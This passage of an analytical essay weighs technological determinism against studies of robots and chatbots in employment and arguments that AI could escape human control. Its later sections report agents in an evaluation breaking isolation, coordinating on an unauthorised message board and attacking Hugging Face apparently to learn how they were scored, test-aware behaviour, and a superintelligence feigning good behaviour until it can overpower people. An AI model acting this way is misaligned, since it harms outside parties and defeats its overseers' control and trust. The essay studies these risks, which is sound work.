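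They used the growth of robots in European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting them. This kept purely American events, such as a dispute between a carmaker and its workers, from distorting the result. They also checked that the areas more exposed to robots had not already been doing worse between 1970 and 1990.

One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of local people with jobs by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 per cent, compared with an area that had no exposure to robots. That is about six jobs lost per robot. Other areas benefit from the cheaper goods that robots produce, so Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model of trade between areas to estimate the national effect. Their estimate was about half as large, at 0.2 percentage points for employment and 0.42 per cent for wages, or 3.3 jobs lost per robot.

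*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied the same method to Germany between 1994 and 2014, and also followed individual workers through social security records. Robots displaced manufacturing workers there too, although the effect was about half as large as in America. *German Robots*, an earlier version of the study, put the loss at two manufacturing jobs for each robot. But new jobs in services made up for the whole loss, so total employment did not fall.

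Most of the adjustment fell on young people, who started their careers in services because factories were hiring fewer of them. Existing workers tended to stay longer with their employers, who moved them to new and often better-paid tasks. Average earnings hardly changed, but the people who stayed gained and those who had to leave lost considerably.

So robots alone did not determine the number of jobs. This does not yet refute outcome determinism, because the difference between the countries might have come from something nobody could choose.

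Labour institutions are the explanation that leaves the most room for choice. Dauth and colleagues found that displacement was concentrated in areas where unions were weak, which suggests that stronger unions led employers to retrain people instead of replacing them. But areas with strong unions may also have had more successful firms. Germany's exports are a rival explanation, because a carmaker that sells more cars abroad can keep its workers even if each car takes less labour. No German government could choose the level of foreign demand. German factories also already had many more robots, and the first robots in a factory may replace more people than later ones do. Finally, the German data continue for seven years after the American data stop.

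The two studies can't distinguish between these explanations. But they make it hard for a determinist to argue that Germany was merely behind and would lose the jobs later, because Germany was ahead of the United States in robots throughout the period.

### Chatbots in Denmark and the United States

Early studies of AI and employment also seem to show different outcomes in two countries. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots should affect early, including software developers, journalists and office clerks. They matched the 2024 survey answers of about 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces to official monthly records of pay and hours up to December 2024.

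They then used a *difference-in-differences* design, which compares how two groups change over time. Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9 per cent more than workers who had neither, but the first group had already earned more before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. After that date, the two groups' earnings and hours changed by almost the same amount. The estimates ruled out average effects larger than 2 per cent, even among people who used chatbots every day.

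The work itself did change. Where employers promoted chatbots, about 17 per cent of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking the chatbot's output. Some teachers who had never used a chatbot had to check whether one had written their students' homework. Users were also somewhat more likely to have changed occupation, often to a better-paid one.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) compared occupations instead of users. It used records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month up to June 2026, and divided occupations into five groups according to how far language models could help with their tasks.

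They found no general loss of jobs. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent after November 2022 in the two most exposed groups of occupations, while it grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people therefore had about 19 per cent fewer jobs in the exposed occupations than if employment there had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them, and there was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

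Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this. By a related measure, the most exposed group fell 18 points behind the least exposed, but the gap halves when they account for the share of graduates in each occupation. The exposed occupations had been falling behind since mid-2020, after a boom early in the pandemic. And while ADP's payroll records show a gap of 13.2 points between 2022 and 2024, a national survey shows only 2.2 points, which could be chance. So the difference between Denmark and the United States may partly reflect how ADP's clients differ from other American employers.

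The two designs could give these results even if both countries had had exactly the same experience, so the results don't show that Danish institutions protected young workers. Suppose there are two software firms, only one of which uses chatbots, and two building firms. Both software firms cut their junior posts from 10 to 8 because their managers expect AI to do the work soon, while the building firms keep 10 each. A Danish-style comparison of the two software firms would find no effect, but an American-style comparison of software with building would find a fall of 20 per cent.

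Humlum and Vestergaard found that early-career employment had declined in several AI-exposed occupations in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. They calculate that young workers' share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points, and that those workplaces could explain at most 0.14 points of the fall. They suggest that the rest might be due to the general economy or to employers who stopped hiring in anticipation of AI.

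They also argue that chatbots have had little effect on people who don't use them. Part of their evidence is that 99.5 per cent of non-users reported no effect on their pay. This is reassuring about people in work, but the survey covered only people who already had jobs in these occupations, so it could not include graduates who had not been hired.

The American researchers have the opposite problem, because ADP's records don't identify the firms. Nobody can use them to check whether the firms that adopted AI were the ones that hired fewer young people. The American data also run 18 months longer, during which the gap widened and AI systems improved, so the studies aren't examining quite the same technology.

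SIEPR, a research institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI in both the United States and Britain. Even if the same pattern appeared everywhere, it would not show that employers had no choice. The American declines are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, and are absent where they mainly use it to help with their work. This difference might reflect employers' decisions, or some jobs might be easier to automate.

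### The view from further away

Like the historian Thomas Misa, Dafoe thought that scale matters, and argued that determinists and their critics can both be right at different scales. Someone who studies one firm for five years sees arguments, accidents and decisions, but across whole societies over a century, many of these cancel out and rivals eliminate the arrangements that cost too much. In 1885, for example, it was still unclear in Britain which kind of bicycle would win, but by 1900 bicycles differed only in small details.

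The robot studies support different verdicts depending on how closely we look.

| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Leading users of robots | Carmakers | Carmakers |
| Factory jobs in areas with more robots | Fewer | Fewer, but a smaller effect |
| Total employment in those areas | Lower | About the same |
| Pay | Lower average wages | Little change on average, with gains for those who stayed and losses for those who left |
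| Who bore most of the loss | Manual and assembly workers | Young people starting work |

The top two rows show that manufacturers in both countries put robots into the same industries, and that robots took over factory work people had done. A historian writing in 2100 might treat the two countries as one case and say that robots moved people out of manufacturing. The countries differ in the other three rows, which contain most of what a car worker or a local mayor would want to know. Outcome determinism looks fairly good as a claim about where factory work was heading, but poor as a claim about whether people would have jobs.

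Neither description is the only correct one, but the broad one fits more places because it contains less detail. Convergence is therefore interesting only if the description rules out some results that could have happened, such as a country gaining factory jobs because it installed many robots.

Broad claims are also harder to test, because there are fewer cases to compare. Dauth and colleagues could compare 402 German counties, but there are only a handful of industrial civilisations, and they aren't independent cases because they have traded with, copied and fought one another for centuries.

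### When there is nowhere left to compare

If a technology affects everybody, there is no unaffected place to show what would have happened without it. Suppose AI reduced the hiring of young people by 10 per cent at every firm, and by a further 5 points at firms that used it. Comparing firms that used AI with those that didn't would reveal only the 5 points. Humlum and Vestergaard call the effect common to all firms, which this comparison misses, the "missing intercept". Like Acemoglu and Restrepo, they use economic models to estimate effects that spread from one place or firm to another, so both sets of estimates depend on the models' assumptions as well as on the data.

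Comparing countries can even lead to the wrong conclusion. Chlorofluorocarbons, gases once used in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer no matter where people release them, and the worst damage is over Antarctica. Southern Chile used very little of these gases but received far more harmful sunlight than many countries that used a lot. Someone who compared each country's use of the gases with its exposure to harmful sunlight might have concluded that the gases were harmless.

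Two countries that look different today may be at different points on the way to the same result, and if that result is irreversible, people may find out too late to avoid it. Kulveit and colleagues fear a loss of influence of this kind, so twenty good years in one country would not refute them. The variety of outcomes with robots also counts for little against Yudkowsky and Soares, because if they are right about superintelligence, nobody will be able to compare the countries that built it with those that didn't.

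People then have to rely on evidence about how the technology works. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued from laboratory chemistry that chlorofluorocarbons would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The United States banned most spray cans that used them in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica.

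## Technologies that act on their own

Chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone by a fixed chemical process, but only after somebody has released them. The outcomes of most technologies likewise depend on people deciding whether to use them and for what purpose. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser, makes some of those decisions itself. If machines came to make all of them, the existence of a capability might determine the outcome.

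### Two meanings of "autonomous"

The word "autonomous" makes this conclusion look easier to reach than it is, because people use it for two different things, neither of which implies the other. *Machine autonomy* is a particular system's ability to select and carry out actions without a human decision at each step. *Autonomous technology* is Ellul's idea that technical development as a whole follows its own course, outside human direction.

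NASA's Perseverance rover has had machine autonomy since it landed on Mars in 2021. A radio signal from Earth takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, too long for anyone to steer the rover around rocks, so it picks its own path. But engineers choose its destination and can tell it to stop, and Congress can end the mission by refusing to fund it.

In the nuclear arms race of the 1950s, by contrast, people flew the bombers and chose the targets. Yet the American stockpile grew from about 1,000 weapons to more than 18,000 under President Eisenhower, who used his farewell address to warn of the arms industry's influence. If any technology has developed outside human direction, nuclear weapons are a good candidate, even though they didn't act on their own.

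If AI agents did most of the research on AI, machines acting on their own could also make technology develop on its own, because development would proceed without a human decision at each step. Even then, the people who own the data centres could stop the research, unless they failed to notice what was happening or the agents could prevent them. Machine autonomy therefore does not by itself imply a loss of control.

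### Wiener, Samuel and a game of checkers

Two computing pioneers argued in *Science* in 1960 about whether people can lose control of machines they have made. Norbert Wiener was an MIT mathematician who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that people can always intervene in a machine they have made. His evidence was a program that learned to play checkers (draughts) better from its own games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the man who had programmed it, and Wiener concluded that the programmer no longer had complete control of it.

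One of Wiener's two main worries was speed. People may be able to understand anything a machine does, but only after it has finished, just as a driver may see a wall too late to brake. An off switch doesn't solve this, because somebody has to know when to press it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, who has sound muscles but can't stand up because he can't feel the position of his legs.

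He also worried about the purpose people give a machine. If they can't step in once it has started, they need to be sure the purpose is the one they really want. He imagined a machine that learned from war games when to launch nuclear weapons. If the rules for scoring the games left out something the country cared about, the machine might choose a strategy that won under those rules but destroyed the country.

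Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, replied that September. A machine is not a genie, he wrote, and "it does not possess a will", in an extract reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that, apart from occasional malfunctions, a machine's output contains only what people have put in. Its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or subsidiary intentions that follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

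Wiener and Samuel disagreed less about whether machines have a will than Samuel's reply suggests. Wiener held that the danger came from what people make of the machine, not from the machine itself, in a remark quoted in the introduction to Steven Pinker's essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. In an interview with U.S. News & World Report, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness". He worried about the machine's independence, which can make it hard to stop even if it doesn't want anything. In 1949 he wrote that "every degree of independence we give the machine is a degree of possible defiance", in a passage quoted by Vice.

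On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes, losing the firm about $460 million. Its staff had the power to intervene but did not know what was wrong. At one point they removed the new software from the machines where it was working properly, which made the losses worse. This is close to Wiener's ataxia, although the software had no will and could not learn.

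Samuel could have used the same example, because the failings were human. Knight's employees had left obsolete code on one machine, and its managers had not installed adequate limits on trading. Samuel still blamed people rather than machines two decades later, when he complained in draft comments on another of Wiener's papers that Wiener's followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings" and called Wiener's fears largely unjustified (Samuel, 1981). He was right that people are responsible because a machine has no will, but that doesn't establish that anyone could have prevented the damage in time.

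Samuel's claim that nothing comes out that has not been put in is harder to defend. He gave his program rules for learning, but not the strategy it used to beat him. If "put in" covers everything that follows from the rules, the claim is true of every program, but it doesn't tell us whether anyone can predict or correct one. He also thought a machine could do nothing until someone had told it how to proceed. Developers of today's models adjust billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, rather than writing such instructions, and often can't explain how it produces those outputs. Vacura (2025) argues in *More than a tool* that such systems' partial autonomy, opacity and unpredictability should make us rethink whether they are mere instruments.

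Samuel's idea of subsidiary intentions has held up better, though its implications would not have reassured him. A program told to finish a job may form the subsidiary aim of getting access that nobody gave it.

Wiener's argument has a gap too, because people don't have to react quickly if they have set limits beforehand. A fuse cuts off a current long before anyone could reach the switch. In one of Wiener's own examples, a bottle factory set to produce as much as possible bankrupts its owner with unsold bottles before he discovers that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Speed is hardly the problem there, and a sensor that stopped the machinery when the warehouse was full would have saved him. But people can only set limits against dangers they have thought of.

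### An argument in four premises

The modern argument that AI will escape human control needs four premises.

1. AI systems can pursue goals without a human decision at each step.
2. They may act against their instructions.
3. Beyond some level of capability, people could not correct them.
4. Somebody will deploy a system of this kind.

The first three are about what AI systems can do and how they behave, while the fourth is about what people will choose. Someone can accept the first three and still think that people can keep control by deciding not to deploy the system. This is roughly the position of Yudkowsky and Soares, who campaign for a halt because they think one is possible.

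If all four premises are true, outcome determinism would hold for the running system from deployment or some time after it, because nothing anyone did from then on would change what the system did. It would not have held earlier, when people still had a choice. Capability determinism doesn't follow, because the premises don't show that anybody had to build the system.

The word "may" in the second premise also limits the conclusion. If systems may act against their instructions, it follows only that people may lose control. To conclude that they certainly will, the argument needs the stronger premise that a system beyond correction would almost certainly act against its instructions.

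All four premises must be true of the same system. Today's agents pursue goals, sometimes disobey, and are in use at thousands of companies, but so far people have been able to switch them off. A superintelligence might be impossible to correct, but nobody has deployed one. Suppose an argument uses today's agents as evidence for the first two premises and superintelligence as evidence for the third. It would then need to explain why a superintelligence would disobey too.

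### What AI agents did in 2026

Few people now dispute that AI systems can carry out long tasks without a human decision at each step, but some object to calling them "agents". In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) responds to the historian Yuval Harari, who had said that AI is an agent and could take power away from us. She argues that machines aren't real agents because they can't act with forethought and intention or reflect on what they do, and that we should therefore think of AI as a tool that stays under human control.

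Whether AI is a tool *should* depend on its design and use, as she partly acknowledges when she warns against becoming too dependent on it. But the first premise requires only that a system choose its steps according to whether they bring some result nearer, and change them when circumstances change. It doesn't require forethought in her sense. A thermostat does this in a very small way. Whether an agent truly intends anything may affect whether we can blame it, but if it breaks into a computer, the owner has the same problem either way.

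In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were being tested on their hacking skills, but nobody had authorised them to attack a real company. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents had attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

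The incident is strong evidence for the second premise, since the agents crossed a boundary that their operators had set. It is weaker evidence of how often agents do so, because the 700 agents worked on the same evaluation and influenced one another through the board, so they were not independent cases. It also doesn't show that the agents had a hidden purpose. If they were trying to understand the scoring, their behavior was much closer to that of Wiener's war-game machine than to a rebellion, because they were still pursuing the aim people had given them, to do well in the test, by means that nobody wanted.

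The dates matter more for the third premise. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, then moved to contain them. So people could still stop these agents but did not know for a week that they needed to. This was not a loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it, because there was a clear way to regain control, although a great deal can happen during a week's delay.

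The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8 per cent. If the runs were independent, this result is consistent with a true rate of about 4 to 14 per cent. At 8 per cent a run, an office that ran an agent 30 times would have a more than 90 per cent chance of at least one unsanctioned action.

That calculation is reliable only if the office resembles the test. Testers choose the tasks, the tools and the wording of the instructions, and they may choose situations that encourage rule-breaking to see whether the system will do it. Such situations may be much rarer in ordinary use. A test may also leave out filters and monitoring that a customer would have. Those differences would make the measured rate too high, but others could make it too low. A model that can recognise a test may behave better in it than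 elsewhere, and an agent that works for weeks has more opportunities to go wrong than one in a short run. A count of unsanctioned actions also gives a trivial one, such as opening the wrong file, the same weight as an attack on another company.

Together, the two pieces of evidence establish that the second premise is true of some current systems. We can infer little from them about what happens when someone tries to correct a much more capable system.

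### Yudkowsky and Soares on superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares think that correcting a superintelligence would be impossible with anything like present methods. They start from the premise that developers grow AI models rather than design them, because training selects numbers that produce good scores, and nobody chooses or can read the goals that result.

A model could behave well throughout training for many different reasons, and those reasons would lead to different behaviour in new circumstances. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution. Our ancestors did better if they liked sweet food, because it contained energy. Once people had the technology, they invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy. Nobody could easily have predicted this from the conditions in which the taste evolved.

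A superintelligence would have far more ways to satisfy an odd preference than any model in training, so they expect its preferences to lead to outcomes we wouldn't like. Because people might switch it off or build a rival, it would have reason to behave well until it could defeat them, which it would then do. They admit that they can't predict how it would win, but someone who plays chess against the best computer program can't predict its moves either and can still be quite sure of losing.

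The argument's last step is that developers would get only one attempt. Engineers usually learn from failures, as they did with steam boilers and aeroplanes, but nobody would survive this failure to learn from it. Developers also could not fully test for it beforehand, because the system would be in a different situation once it had a chance of defeating us.

This last point seems to me the most difficult to answer, and the comparison with evolution the least convincing.

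Developers can test a model, look inside it for the sources of bad behaviour and retrain it, whereas nothing in evolution could detect that people were inventing sweeteners and change their tastes in response. Developers' methods are unreliable, which makes failure possible, perhaps likely, but not almost certain.

The single attempt matters more if dangerous capabilities arrive suddenly. If they arrive gradually, developers will see smaller failures first, and the July 2026 incident may have been one of them. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a warning doesn't help much if people don't understand what caused it. OpenAI's second incident, in September, gives them some support, because it happened after the company had strengthened its controls. However, the company then paused some of the work on its most capable models. So far the failures have been small enough for people to respond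 to, but we would see this whether or not a much larger one is coming.

### What the halting problem does and doesn't prove

Some computer scientists have tried to prove the third premise mathematically. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal publication 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that containment is impossible in principle. They rely on Alan Turing's proof that the *halting problem* is *undecidable*. The problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run for ever, and undecidable means that no single method always gives the correct answer.

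For any program T, we can write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then does something that harms people. The new program harms people if T stops, and never harms anyone if T runs forever. A checker that could always determine whether a program would harm people could therefore determine whether T stops, for every T. Turing proved that this is impossible, so no such checker can exist.

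The proof is valid, but intelligence plays no part in it. It applies to programs in any ordinary programming language, including programs that ran on 1960s computers. It therefore can't show that control is lost *beyond some level of capability*, as the third premise claims. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that we run billions of programs without proof that they are safe, and that we are confident enough in them for practical purposes. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence. They may be right, but the reason would have to come from an argument like Yudkowsky and Soares's, not from the halting problem.

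Undecidability also means that no single method works for all programs, though people may still be able to settle the question for a particular one. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with simple imaginary computers that have only five working states. When they wrote, about 40 of these machines seemed to run for ever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online group, many of them amateurs, settled every remaining case, and a computer checked the proof. Nobody has yet done the same for machines with six states.

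Their definition of containment requires a strategy that stops the machine when it would do harm and *allows it otherwise*. A cautious gatekeeper can drop the second requirement. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example based on Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program searches for an even number that isn't, and opens a safe if it finds one. Nobody knows whether the program will ever open the safe, because knowing would settle a problem unsolved since 1742, but a gatekeeper can still refuse to run it.

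Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper who watches programs run can eventually catch every one that opens the safe, but no set of checkable rules can identify all the programs that never will. With a time limit, she can always determine whether a program will open the safe, but for some programs no method is much faster than running them for the whole period. These difficult cases were rare among 2.2 million random programs. Their rarity would offer little reassurance if an AI system were trying to write difficult programs, but a gatekeeper who rejects whatever she can't verify would reject those too. She would also reject some harmless and perhaps very useful programs.

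Programmers already accept this trade-off when they use a type system, a set of rules that a compiler checks before a program runs. One such rule might be that the program never tries to divide a name by a number. Type systems also reject some programs that would have worked. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) cites them as a case in which restricting how people write programs makes chosen properties checkable but reduces flexibility.

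Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply the same idea to AI. They agree that no method can check an arbitrary system, and conclude that developers should build systems from parts with proven properties instead of checking them afterwards. They suggest limiting systems to designs that always stop. Developers could in principle test such a system on every possible input, but a 300-bit input has about 10<sup>90</sup> possible values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A more practical method is to check each output before releasing it and replace it with a harmless one if it fails.

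Melo and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in that method. First, someone has to write a test that recognises a bad output, which may be the hardest part of the problem. Second, an agent uses a model's outputs repeatedly in a loop, so checking each output doesn't cover their combined effect. For example, ten emails that are each harmless may together reveal a company's secrets. A counter that stops the agent after a fixed number of steps restores the guarantee that it will stop, but the agent may still behave badly before then.

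Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that a check on a fixed system no longer applies once the system changes itself. He proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a safe system will still be safe after its next change, and concludes that only narrow systems can have lasting guarantees. He is right that checking a system once is not enough. But his proof is again about all possible changes, so an operator could allow only those she can verify. He also equates generality with the ability to carry out any computation. Every common programming language has that ability, so his distinction between narrow and general systems is not the one most people have in mind.

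Alfonseca and colleagues have a better reply. Engineers have verified restricted systems, such as those that schedule trains, but they say nobody could restrict a superintelligence in this way and still expect it to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. This claim about usefulness is partly right. People could let a system compute anything and restrict what it was connected to. For example, it might design a drug that chemists would then make and test. That would be slower than letting it run the laboratory, so somebody would be tempted to remove the restriction.

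A bank can't prove that a cashier will never steal, so it limits the money in her till and counts it every evening. People can control something, in the sense of being able to stop or correct it, without perfectly predicting what it will do, but only if it can't overcome the limits they set.

### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor build their case on limits of this kind. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. They think power depends on what people let a system do, whereas writers who fear superintelligence tend to assume that it comes with capability. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think it is better for safeguards to limit what a system can do than to target its goals. They recommend methods engineers already use, such as monitoring, automatic shut-offs, and giving each program only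 the access it needs.

A chess program is far more capable at chess than any human, but it has no power beyond the board. Similarly, an agent that could forge a perfect payment order could not steal much from a bank that required two employees to approve each large payment in person.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a capable enough system will acquire power that nobody meant to give it. It might ask people for what it needs. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on social media, although its human creator managed the money. A system might also take what it needs. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents communicated with one another and reached Hugging Face, though they had no permission to do either. Dally claims that a system can affect only what people have connected it to, which was true in this case only in the sense that some route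 existed.

The incident counts against any version of Narayanan and Kapoor's view that relies on permissions alone. Access rules are mostly software, and finding flaws in software is one of the capabilities at issue. Capability and power are still different for such systems, but they can use capability to gain power. A supporter of the view could reply that OpenAI's isolation was badly made, that better monitoring would have revealed 70,000 messages long before the attack, and that defenders can use AI to find the same flaws first. The first two points seem fair. The third depends on whether defenders find the flaws before attackers do, and the result might be different for a bank, which can afford good defences, than for a small hospital, which can't.

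In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with three of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which developers may lose control of superintelligent systems within a few years. Both sides agreed that alignment is unsolved, that people should not put AI in charge of critical systems, and that a strong form of general AI would not be a normal technology if somebody built and deployed it soon. Narayanan and Kapoor thus come close to accepting that the third premise could be true of a strong enough system. The two sides still disagree mainly about whether such a system will arrive soon and how much power people will hand to it before they can trust it.

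### The decision to run the system

The fourth premise is the only one that people could decide to make false. It can hold even if nobody wants a system that is beyond control, because a developer who wrongly believes its system is safe will deploy it too, and one such developer is enough. Suppose each developer able to build such a system has an independent 5 per cent chance of making this mistake. The chance that at least one of them makes it is about 10 per cent with two developers and about 40 per cent with ten. Measures that keep the number of capable developers small, such as controls on chips, would therefore reduce the risk even if they made no developer more careful.

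Competition pushes developers towards deployment, as the payoffs in the original game showed, but some commercial pressure discourages it. In October 2023 a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the following year. Companies had good reason to learn from this. The example is encouraging for systems whose first serious accident can be survived and traced to its source, but not for the systems that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

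The decisive moment may also come before deployment. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, not while customers were using them. If testing a system can harm outsiders, the choice that matters is whether to run it with access to anything valuable. A company makes that choice in private, before regulators or the public know the system exists, so rules that apply only when a product goes on sale would not cover it.

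After that, people might not lose the ability to choose all at once. A running model needs chips and electricity, so for some time its operators could cut it off if they knew they had to. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a superintelligence would give them no reason to do so until it was too late. If they are right, people would not know when they had lost the ability to choose. In the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people might lose that ability even if every system obeyed its instructions.

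A trained model does nothing until somebody runs it. Before the evaluation began in July, OpenAI could have cancelled it, strengthened the isolation, or assigned someone to watch the agents' messages. The attack was over by 13 July, before the company knew there was an attack to stop.
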